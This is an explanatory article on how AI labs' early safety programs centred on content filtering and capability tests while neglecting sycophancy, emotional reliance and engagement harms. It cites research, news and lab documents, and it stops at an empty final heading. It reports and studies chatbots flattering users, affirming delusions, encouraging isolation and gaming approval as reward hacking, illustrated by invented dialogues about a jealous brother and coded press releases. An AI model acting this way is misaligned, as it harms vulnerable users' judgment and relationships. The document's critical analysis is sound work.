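# How AI labs' early safety programs left out flattery, emotional reliance and engagement harms

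## What a lab's safety program is, and which harms are in question

The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called labs. Each lab's safety program consists of the policies, teams, tests and release decisions that it calls safety. Between about 2020 and 2025, the leading labs built these programs mainly around content filtering (sorting messages into allowed and forbidden categories and refusing or blocking the forbidden ones) and testing whether new models had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Product teams and the staff who shaped the model's behavior were mostly responsible for how a chatbot flatters people, befriends them and keeps them coming back, and they could seldom stop a release on those grounds.

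The division between the harms that labs covered and those they left out was never clean. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tested how its models answered questions about suicide well before it tested whether they encouraged unhealthy attachment. Researchers, some of them at the labs, wrote about flattery and attachment before either became a public scandal. A claim that the labs "left out" these harms therefore has to specify which harm, which part of the program and which year.

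### How a chatbot gets its manner

Engineers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a neural network on a very large amount of text until it can predict how a passage continues. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. If the text is "I can't sleep again", the model may continue it as a novel, a song or a medical forum thread.

Post-training is everything that comes after pre-training, and it shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI describes the steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of an April 2025 ChatGPT update that it withdrew because the model flattered users. Staff first fine-tune the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring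 kinds of answer more likely.

A reward signal is a score, and labs use several at once. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's rules on behavior, and whether users like it. The weight on each score matters as much as the choice of scores, and changing a weight can make training reward flattery that nobody asked for. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan and only two signals count, accuracy and user approval. A candid answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy carries only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60. These numbers are made up, and real training is far messier.

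Post-training also supplies much of a chatbot's persona, meaning its consistent tone, character and manner. A base model can continue any text, but OpenAI explains in its *Model Spec* (2025) that fine-tuning on conversations has taught its models to play a single participant, the assistant. The rest of the persona comes from the system prompt, text that a company places before the conversation and that users typically do not see. OpenAI can add a system prompt in ChatGPT, and outside developers who build on its models write their own, so the same model can be a terse coding aid in one app and a devoted companion in another.

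Developers choose a model's persona and can revise it often. In the year after GPT-4o came to ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model that focused on personality and helpfulness. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, gives the goal for ChatGPT's default personality as "warm, thoughtful, and helpful without seeking to form emotional bonds". The essay also argues against giving the assistant a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, which it says would invite unhealthy dependence. A company that wanted users to be more attached could make the opposite choices.

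### Harm without a forbidden message

Relational harm is harm that comes from how a chatbot relates to a user over time. In an invented case, a man who has fallen out with his brother over a loan asks a chatbot to help him word a message. It does, and adds that he has been more patient than most people would be. A few days later he writes that he is tired of explaining himself to everyone, and the chatbot answers that he never has to explain himself here. On Friday he mentions that a friend has invited him out but he would rather stay in and talk. The chatbot tells him that rest is a good choice and that it enjoys their evenings. He asks whether his brother has always been jealous of him. The chatbot has only his side, but it replies that the pattern does look like jealousy. Six weeks later, he spends three hours a night in the chat, has stopped answering his brother and no longer hears from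 the friend.

A reviewer with a list of forbidden content would pass every one of those replies. They contain no violence, sex, crime or self-harm, and one or two are what a kind friend might say. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests score one reply at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many replies that each look harmless. The researchers read 114 conversations that 110 adults had with the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI and donated for research. Annotators found behavior related to excessive reliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages.

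The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds. The two most common behaviors on the team's list were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a real companion, and neither is harmful in itself. Signs of actual harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, though a transcript can show only the harm that a user writes about. Nguyen and colleagues therefore distinguish how a person relies on a chatbot from what happens to the person as a result.

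Judging harm also requires a baseline, since the man with the loan might have cut off his brother without using a chatbot. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count people as harmed if they end up worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is more useful for judging a lab, because the lab controls the design. In this case, it means asking whether the man would have been better off with a chatbot that asked how his brother saw the loan.

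Knox and colleagues acknowledge that most of their causal claims are hypotheses still to be tested. Nobody can observe the same six weeks twice to compare outcomes, so the nearest practical substitute is an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and others the old one while the company compares their behavior. OpenAI runs such tests before releases. The measures it listed in 2025 were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns, which would not show whether a user had lost a friend.

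Relational harm covers several problems that can occur separately. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is true or good for them. The reply about the jealous brother is an example. Sycophancy doesn't require intimacy, since a model can praise broken code in its first answer to a user.

Emotional reliance is a user's attachment to a chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition is close to OpenAI's wording in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Studies use the term differently, which matters when comparing them. Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional reliance" for any turning to an AI for emotional support, and "overreliance" for the kind that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. A person could come to rely in this way on a chatbot that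 never flatters, simply because it is available in the middle of the night.

A chatbot supports a delusion when it affirms a belief that has no basis in reality. OpenAI gives the example of a user who thinks aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. OpenAI wants the model to take the fear seriously and state plainly that no aircraft can do this. Agreeing would also be sycophantic, but here the user may be seriously ill, and judging whether an answer is good takes clinical knowledge. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate its models' replies.

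A company designs for retention when it picks features or tunes a model to raise the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as a system its makers explicitly optimized for engagement. They list a related cause of harm in designs that serve only what a user wants right now, like giving a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. High retention doesn't prove harm by itself, since people also come back to useful products. OpenAI relies on this distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it describes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It is hard to decide which time is beneficial and who should make that judgment.

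### Four kinds of document, and what each binds a lab to do

Much of the evidence about safety programs comes from documents the labs publish themselves, which vary considerably in how firmly they commit a lab. OpenAI has published all four main kinds.

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose change log goes back to February 2021, forbids users and developers to use its services to promote suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or to exploit others' vulnerabilities. OpenAI keeps the right to cut off anyone who breaks these rules, but it promises little in the policy about how its own chatbot will behave. The list does not include flattery or emotional reliance, which is unsurprising because a user does not break a rule by being flattered. However, a developer who built a companion app to prey on lonely people might well break the rule on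 vulnerabilities.

A capability framework is a set of rules that a lab publishes and must itself follow. The rules cover how the lab tests whether a model could enable very large harms, and what it must do if so. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits not to release a model that crosses the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development. An internal group of leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

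In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards under these rules. But a lab can rewrite its own rules, and OpenAI was doing so in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The law now limits that freedom somewhat. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* because a California statute and a European Union code of practice both call for such a document.

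In a model spec, a lab states how it wants its models to behave. Of the four kinds of document, this one comes closest to addressing relational harm, and OpenAI's spec lists avoiding sycophancy among its default behaviors. But a spec is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 version that its models in use do not yet fully reflect it. The company has since said it usually writes the text to describe behavior up to three months ahead. The spec also does not cover the whole product, which includes features such as memory. A lab can revise its spec at any time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a change in August 2026 that clarified the principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens". If a model falls short of the spec, OpenAI has a bug to fix, but the spec alone does not oblige it to withhold the model.

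A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its testing and known risks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings under that framework with each release of a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. This promise concerns disclosure, and a lab can still describe a risk in a system card and release the model the same day. In 2025 OpenAI said it published system cards for "big new launches", which does not obviously include an update that mainly changes a model's manner.

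### Four degrees of inclusion

Some of these documents bind a lab much more than others, so a mention of a harm in one of them shows little about how the lab treats it. A more useful measure is the degree of inclusion, meaning how fully a safety program covers a given harm. A lab may name the harm in a document, study it, measure it in each new model before release, or use that measurement as a blocking test, which can stop a release if the model fails. Labs need not reach these degrees in this order, and the degree for a given harm can differ between labs or within one lab from one year to the next.

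OpenAI's review process in April 2025 is a good example because the company described it in detail a week after the flattering update went out. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for a while, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

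Even when a lab measured a harm, the results did not necessarily influence a launch. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but it had used such tests more to track progress than to hold a model back.

Suicide was a more established part of the safety program. OpenAI grouped its tests of answers about suicide and health with its blocking tests, as safety evaluations. But it said the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, so a poor score on suicide alone might not have stopped a release. When OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models in October 2025, it described its existing measures for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding".

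## What labs knew about attachment and flattery before 2025

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional attachment to chatbots in 2020, two years before ChatGPT launched. Over the next four years, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind described much of what would later go wrong, and measured it in a few cases, but little of their work could delay a release.

### Replika and the ban on adult content

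Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, promises a chatbot that is "always on your side". Luka was one of OpenAI's early partners, according to The Decoder, and Replika ran on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to outside developers. Use of Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely.

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told them that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that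 they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model herself by asking it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. A debate about companionship and emotional manipulation spread through company memos and Slack channels. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology at all, while others said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

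The argument from adult choice had some merit. Taking a companion away can also hurt people, as Replika's users found when the company later shut off erotic chat. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who turned to the app when the pandemic closed his business and spent three years in a digital love affair with an avatar called Lily Rose. But the argument assumes that adults are choosing freely, which is hard to take for granted with people who say they depend on an app to keep suicidal thoughts in check.

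Replika and OpenAI eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to bar developers from using its tools for "adult content". Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat the ban as part of the Replika story. Adler's *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his October 2025 New York Times essay, traces it to a different customer. In spring 2021, when he led product safety, his team found that a text-based role-playing game built on OpenAI's model kept turning into sexual fantasy, some of it involving children or violent abduction. Sometimes the players started it and sometimes the AI did. By one analysis, more than 30 percent of players' conversations were explicitly lewd.

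Adler does not name the game, but his description fits AI Dungeon. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says the game's makers learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. They reported this to OpenAI, then their only supplier of language models, and OpenAI changed its content policy.

The two accounts can both be true. Adler writes that his team worried less about erotica itself than about how intensely users were attached to chatbots, and how dangerous volatile sexual exchanges could be for people in poor mental health. But the 2021 ban that came out of the debate restricted content and did not address attachment. A companion app could have obeyed it while keeping a lonely person talking until four in the morning, as long as the conversation wasn't sexual. Krueger's tests had a similar limit, since they checked answers that a reviewer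 can judge one at a time.

OpenAI had therefore named the problem, studied it a little and tightened its terms for customers, but it had not measured attachment to its own models. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The episode supports her claim, although she and Adler were both speaking in 2025, after the harms had become news.

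### DeepMind's list of risks and the rules for Sparrow

While OpenAI's staff argued about one customer, a DeepMind team sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The fifth area, human-computer interaction harms, covers harms from trusting a chatbot too much or treating it as human. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), a survey of ethics statements in language research, credits the team with introducing this category, though Dinan and colleagues had a similar one called trust and relationships.

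Weidinger and colleagues invented an example in which a user writes that they feel anxious and sad and could do with therapy or a friend, and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. The team expected people to credit a fluent chatbot with empathy and sound reasoning, and then rely on it in ways that could hurt them. This could happen even if users knew the chatbot was a machine. The team cited research in which people who knew this still responded more socially to human-like chatbots. If that is right, a notice reminding users that they are talking to an AI will do little to prevent this.

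The team also anticipated the engagement problem, a year before ChatGPT was released. They compared chatbots to recommender systems, the software that picks the next video on a website, and cited research finding that such systems could induce excessive use. A chatbot tuned for the same metrics might lower people's well-being and leave them feeling that their time was "not well spent". They added that what people confide in conversation could help someone build "addictive applications".

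Even so, most of the category is about misplaced trust and lost privacy, and it has no separate entry for users drifting away from friends and family. Weidinger and colleagues also labeled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and they put both overreliance and the exploitation of trust under "anticipated", noting that further analysis was needed. By then, Replika users had been writing on forums about how much they needed their companions, and OpenAI staff had been reading those posts. Weidinger's team wrote that there was little research on how people interact with powerful chatbots, partly because researchers in the field could seldom get access to the models.

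On the scale of inclusion, this counts as naming the harms, in fairly detailed form. Weidinger and colleagues traced the harms partly to product design and listed product design among the remedies, so people who only train models could not do some of the work. The team kept the idea when it later revised the list. *Not My Voice!* (2024) records that the revised list includes a class called "human autonomy and integrity harms".

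DeepMind went much further with Sparrow, a research chatbot that answers factual questions with the help of web searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for Sparrow. One reads "Do not build a relationship to the user." Another forbids Sparrow from claiming preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs, and two more forbid it from pretending to have a body or a human life history. The team classed all four as harm rules and took them from the passage on overreliance in the 2021 list.

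The team trained Sparrow to follow these rules. They showed a paid rater one rule and asked them to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break it. The rater then judged whether it had. The team trained a second model on thousands of these judgments to predict when a reply would break a rule, and used its predictions as a reward signal. Sparrow's total reward for a reply was a score for how much raters would like it, plus the average of its scores on the rules, minus penalties for length and bad formatting.

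Models broke the rule on feelings most often. Raters found violations in 41% of 4,302 ratings, compared with 28% of 2,555 for the relationship rule and 9% for the rule on threats. These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because most of the raters were trying to provoke violations and the conversations came from many models, some of them early. The finished Sparrow broke the rule in only 8% of conversations where raters tried to make it do so. Training failed to help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The rules on feelings and relationships were not among these, which suggests that in 2022 a lab could already train a chatbot to stop posing as a friend.

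This evidence has limits. Glaese and colleagues chose information-seeking conversation over chit-chat because harm is easier to define there, so they avoided the setting where attachment is most likely. None of their rules mentions flattery, and they said the rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use. Many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them. A reply that claimed to care about the user could therefore lose points for breaking a rule and regain them from raters' preferences.

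Glaese and colleagues also said that rules of this kind catch only harms that someone can identify from a single example. The rules miss harms that show up in aggregate, such as a chatbot rarely mentioning women scientists, even if it never insults them. Their concern was bias, but the same limit applies to relational harm. DeepMind measured relational behavior and trained against it in a research model, and no public launch depended on the result.

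### Flattery as a problem of truthfulness

The labs' concern about sycophancy had a different origin. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a researcher who warned in 2021 of "sycophant models", AI systems that "single-mindedly pursue human approval". A model can earn approval by being right or by seeming right to the person judging it. People who cannot tell the difference can no longer check the model, and this matters more as models take on work that is harder to check.

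Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Perez and colleagues published work on the problem that year. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), by a team at Google, cited that work and extended the existing tests. These tests give a model a question along with the user's opinion and count how often it repeats that opinion. On three such tasks, a small version of Google's PaLM model repeated the user's view 26.0% more often after instruction training than before it. Larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, and the team saw no clear reason why.

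The Google team then showed the model simple sums that were plainly wrong. The model correctly disagreed when the user offered no opinion, but tended to agree when the user endorsed the wrong answer. The team called this a basic form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model a little further on examples in which a statement's truth does not depend on the user's opinion of it.

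Sums make a good test of flattery because they have right answers, and their use also shows that the researchers were concerned with accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, a 2026 paper that reviews this literature, describes it as treating flattery as "a problem of truthfulness and reliability". Later experiments on why training on approval produces flattery largely kept that framing. It does take users into account, since wrong answers leave them worse off. But if a model agrees with a man that his brother has always been jealous of him, there is no answer key to check it against, and a test that counts wrong answers can't record that the brothers have stopped speaking.

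The narrower test for sycophancy would still have been worth running. Adler estimates that it costs less than $10 in computing power. Anthropic measured sycophancy in 2022, although this does not show that a bad score could have delayed a Claude release. OpenAI's release process still had no such test in 2025.

### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing search chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, made front-page news for its behavior. A little over a week after its launch, users were reporting replies that read as angry, frightened or confused. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that the chatbot told a Washington Post journalist it felt "betrayed and angry" when it learned the user's profession. In another long conversation, it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

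Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats. In *The new Bing & Edge*, it announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the model lost the context of the old one. Microsoft said very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft had seen the problem in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft also reported that 71% of users gave Bing's answers a thumbs-up.

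Microsoft's cap limited the length of a conversation, while most safeguards of the time acted on its content. But Microsoft chose the number to keep the model on track, without reference to how users were faring, and anyone could start a new session immediately. The company reassured people that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. That share is negligible for a search engine, but those long conversations are the ones to examine for attachment.

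Users asked for longer chats, and by March 8 Microsoft had raised the limits to 10 turns per session and 120 per day, as Digital Trends (2023) reported. If the cap protected anyone from growing attached to Bing, it did so by accident, because nobody had tested for that harm. Inside OpenAI, the episode started a conversation about "misaligned models" and how they might manipulate people. For a different purpose, OpenAI also hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

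### Warnings inside Google

In December 2022, two months before the Bing launch, Google's safety experts showed executives a slide deck on the dangers of people becoming too emotionally attached to chatbots. They said people who took life advice from an AI could suffer "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency". The New York Times revealed the deck in August 2023, and NDTV relayed its report in *Google Is Developing An AI Assistant That Offers Life Advice* (2023).

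The deck came to light because Google was testing more or less what the experts had warned about. DeepMind was working on at least 21 kinds of tools, including ones for life advice, planning and tutoring, and the contractor Scale AI had assembled more than 100 experts to test them. In one sample question, a user who could not afford to attend a close friend's destination wedding asked how to tell her. That question seems to pose little danger by itself, but such a tool becomes worrying when someone takes every question like it there first.

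Firstpost, drawing on the same report, described the work as a shift from Google's earlier caution. A DeepMind spokeswoman replied that many such evaluations were always under way and that isolated samples did not represent the product road map. That is a fair point, since companies also test tools to decide whether to release them. The deck shows that executives had heard the warning by the end of 2022, but it doesn't show that they had attached any test or condition to it. The reports describe no response beyond naming the harm at a high level.

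Google's researchers kept publishing warnings. In an April 2024 paper on advanced AI assistants, DeepMind researchers cautioned that some people could form inappropriately close bonds with the assistants, according to PetaPixel's *Google Researchers Warn That People Could Get Too Close to AI Avatars* (2024). Dupré, in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*, describes a paper in which Google's scientists wrote that a user could be "persuaded to take their own life". Months later Google struck a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, whose business was companion chatbots. Research papers do not bind the people who negotiate deals, and in a company as large as Google, one group can act without regard to what another group knows.

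### Emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a release document dated August 8, has a section called "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". At the time, the company was preparing a voice mode for GPT-4o that could answer in about a third of a second, close to the pace of human conversation.

OpenAI reported there that some early testers had used language that might indicate they were forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these instances seemed benign but needed study over longer periods. It wrote that people might come to need less human contact, which could benefit the lonely but might harm healthy relationships. It also noted that the model always lets users interrupt it, which would be rude between people, and that long use might shift social norms. It added that a model that remembers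 details about users and completes tasks for them is a compelling product, but that users may come to depend on it.

This describes the risk well, but it appears under the heading "Societal Impacts", alongside health, scientific capabilities and underrepresented languages. OpenAI put the risks it had tested under "Observed safety challenges, evaluations and mitigations". These included imitating a user's voice, identifying a speaker, and producing erotic or violent speech. OpenAI gave no number for emotional reliance, but it did for several of these tested risks. For example, the share of cases in which the model properly refused to identify a speaker rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one.

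The "Societal Impacts" heading doesn't by itself explain that gap, because OpenAI ran 22 tests of medical knowledge for the health section under the same heading. More than 100 outside red teamers, people hired to probe a model for faults, had also covered "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks" among other areas. OpenAI developed quantitative tests from their findings on other subjects but wrote a few paragraphs on this one.

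OpenAI also knew how to study a model's effect on people over time, because it did so for persuasion. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in the United States to test whether GPT-4o's voice could shift their political preferences, and surveyed them again a week later to see whether any change had lasted. Persuasion was one of four categories in the company's capability framework at the time, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI allowed itself to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below in these categories once safeguards were in place. It rated GPT-4o medium because of the model's written political persuasion.

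Emotional reliance was not scored, so it could not have affected that rating. OpenAI said that it intended "to further study the potential for emotional reliance". That fall, when users already had the new voice, OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at MIT on the company's first study of how attached people were to ChatGPT.

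## How content filtering defined harm one message at a time

While emotional reliance was still a subject for further study, OpenAI had a working system for harms that a reviewer could recognize in a piece of text. A policy listed forbidden uses, annotators sorted messages into categories, software enforced the categories, and a test set measured how often enforcement failed. In practice, a message counted as safe if it fell into none of the categories.

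### From a list of rules to a failure rate

In November 2021, OpenAI added content guidelines to its rules for developers, who at the time also had to register their applications with the company. OpenAI dropped the registration requirement on November 9, 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. A reviewer can ask what sort of relationship an application offers its users, which is much harder to tell from a stream of messages.

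In the wording of April 2024, OpenAI told users, among other things, not to develop weapons, defraud or bully anyone, or sexualize children. To find such material among millions of messages, the company needed a classifier, a model that reads a text and scores how likely it is to belong to each category. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built one. It has five main categories:

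- **Sexual content** depicts sexual behavior, with an exception for medical and educational material.
- **Hateful content** threatens, insults or demeans people because of the group they belong to.
- **Violence** covers text that depicts or supports physical violence, except in neutral descriptions.
- **Self-harm** covers graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it.
- **Harassment** is content that someone could use to torment or annoy people in real life.

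The classifier also gives separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence, so each text gets eight scores.

Annotators labeled thousands of examples to train the classifier, and the team spent most of its effort getting those labels right. Undesired content is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled included self-harm, so an annotator who never marked a prompt as self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. For each category, auditors therefore checked ten examples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model had flagged as suspicious, rather than a random sample of all labels. When annotators and auditors disagreed, the team discussed the case and rewrote the instructions.

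The team also had to find enough examples to label. In one experiment, an early version of the classifier scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and the team picked about 2,000 for annotators, favoring those with high or uncertain scores. This raised the share of self-harm examples from 0.09% to 1.85%. For the rarest categories, the team used GPT-3 to write examples, such as a forum post by a teenager about a friend who cuts herself.

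A lab can enforce the labels either by running the classifier on live conversations or by training the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it checks prompts, replies and uploads in ChatGPT with an internal version of its moderation tool. Refusal training happens during post-training and makes the model less likely to write the forbidden text in the first place. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes removing some erotic material from the training text and teaching the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Meta listed crime, hate, self-harm and eating disorders among the risks it wanted to reduce when it trained Llama 2 on human feedback.

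In the last step, staff build a test set of prompts that might draw out forbidden answers, run the model on them and have a second model grade the results. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing the relevant policy disallows. If 12 of 1,000 answers break the policy, the model scores 0.988, which the company can compare with the next version's score. Flattery doesn't lower the score unless the lab has a policy against it. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance only in October 2025.

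### What the filter did well

Filtering and refusal training address failures like the ones Gretchen Krueger found in her 2020 tests. The people who built the filter also knew about emotional attachment. Steven Adler co-wrote the 2022 paper, and Krueger appears in its acknowledgments for giving feedback.

Their classifier worked fairly well. On a public test set, where a score of 1 means perfect separation of undesired texts from the rest, it scored 0.97 for sexual content and 0.81 for self-harm, but only 0.61 for extremely graphic violence. Perspective, the best-known tool of the time for detecting toxic comments, had no self-harm category. OpenAI has since made its moderation model free for outside developers, so a small company can screen for threats and sexual content involving children without building its own classifier.

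These scores measure detection, not how many people the filter kept from harm. But only about 0.04% of prompts mentioned self-harm, so without the filter a human reviewer would have to read about 2,500 prompts to find one.

Filtering single messages also made practical sense as a first tool for a company with few staff and fast-growing traffic. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that harmful content is "tangible" because it usually appears in a text or an image that someone can point to. Two annotators can read the same threat, compare their labels and settle a disagreement. To detect dependence, the paper says, a company might have to moderate a whole dialogue, or several dialogues with the same person. A filter for single messages doesn't need that record of a user's conversations, which is better for privacy.

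Markov and colleagues warned that there was "no silver bullet for content moderation" and recommended using their categories alongside other safeguards. They also acknowledged that only about 5% of their training examples were in languages other than English.

### Harms with no category

OpenAI has since expanded the list to 13 categories, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). They are subdivisions of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and none is about how a chatbot relates to a user.

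Replies that flatter a user, encourage emotional reliance or agree with a delusion therefore pass, as would the replies about the jealous brother. Harassment, perhaps the nearest category, covers hostile language, so it misses a chatbot that uses kind words to draw someone away from friends. A companion chatbot that answers "goodbye" by asking the user to stay a little longer breaks no rule either.

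One category on the list does concern a person's state of mind, covering text in which the speaker says they are harming themselves or intend to. A user who has become dependent or delusional may therefore set off the filter once they write about suicide or violence, but by then the relationship may have been doing damage for months.

Adding a "flattery" category would solve only part of this problem, because the classifier learned to judge messages from a few words. Markov and colleagues deleted words from training examples for as long as the classifier remained confident in its verdict. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining fragments were in fact unsafe. This suited the classifier's purpose, since 16 characters are enough for a slur or a threat, but they are too few to show that a chatbot has agreed with someone every night for months.

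### Two hundred messages below the threshold

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her employer's press releases might contain messages meant for her, and they exchange 200 messages about it. The filter blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more in any category. None of the messages involve sex, hate or violence, so the highest score is 0.06 and the filter blocks nothing.

At the start, she thinks there is a 5% chance that she is right, or odds of 1 to 19. Each reply agrees with her a little, and she treats it as weak evidence that multiplies her odds by 1.05. After *n* replies, her odds are (1/19) × 1.05ⁿ.

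| Replies so far | A typical reply | Highest filter score so far | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It's natural to notice patterns like this. | 0.02 | 5% |
| 25 | You read these more closely than most people. | 0.03 | 15% |
| 50 | That wording is hard to put down to chance. | 0.04 | 38% |
| 75 | I can see why you feel it speaks to you. | 0.06 | 67% |
| 100 | Yes, this one does seem written for you. | 0.06 | 87% |

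These numbers are invented, but they show why stricter settings wouldn't help much. No single reply raises her confidence by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If the company lowered the threshold to 0.05, it would catch one or two of these messages, along with a large amount of crime fiction and many medical questions. Adding up the scores wouldn't work either, because 200 messages about baking bread could produce the same total. The company would need to score replies for agreement with unfounded beliefs and track that score across the whole conversation. It would also have to decide which beliefs are unfounded, which is easy if she believes that press releases contain coded messages but much harder if she believes that her brother is jealous.

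The woman's mistake is to treat the replies as evidence when the chatbot would have agreed with her anyway. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this error with a user who updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability but doesn't suspect that the chatbot is sycophantic. Each conversation starts with the user 50% confident and runs for 100 rounds, with 10,000 conversations for each rate of sycophancy. The user became convinced of something false more often as sycophancy increased. A chatbot that made things up but wasn't sycophantic did less damage. The simulation shows that this can happen even to a rational user, though not how often it happens to real people.

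A long run of agreement may also change how the chatbot behaves. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined 50 matched pairs of conversations across six models, each pairing a delusional user with one who was only distressed. In the delusional conversations, models that had gone longer without questioning the user's premises were less likely to step in when the conversation turned to harm, with a correlation of −0.44. With distressed users the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.26, so the problem seems to be accepting false beliefs rather than agreeableness in general. Other forms of sycophancy did not show this pattern. The correlation can't rule out that some models are worse at both questioning premises and stepping in.

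*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes one such conversation, in which a user talked with the model Qwen 3 32B about whether AI is conscious. The model hedged at first, then increasingly encouraged the user's belief that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, even though the user mentioned that their family was worried. The researchers repeated the conversation while keeping the model's internal activity close to that of its default persona. This time the model did not reinforce the delusion and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. This is only one example, but the fix worked by stabilizing the model's persona, which a message filter does not do.

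### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

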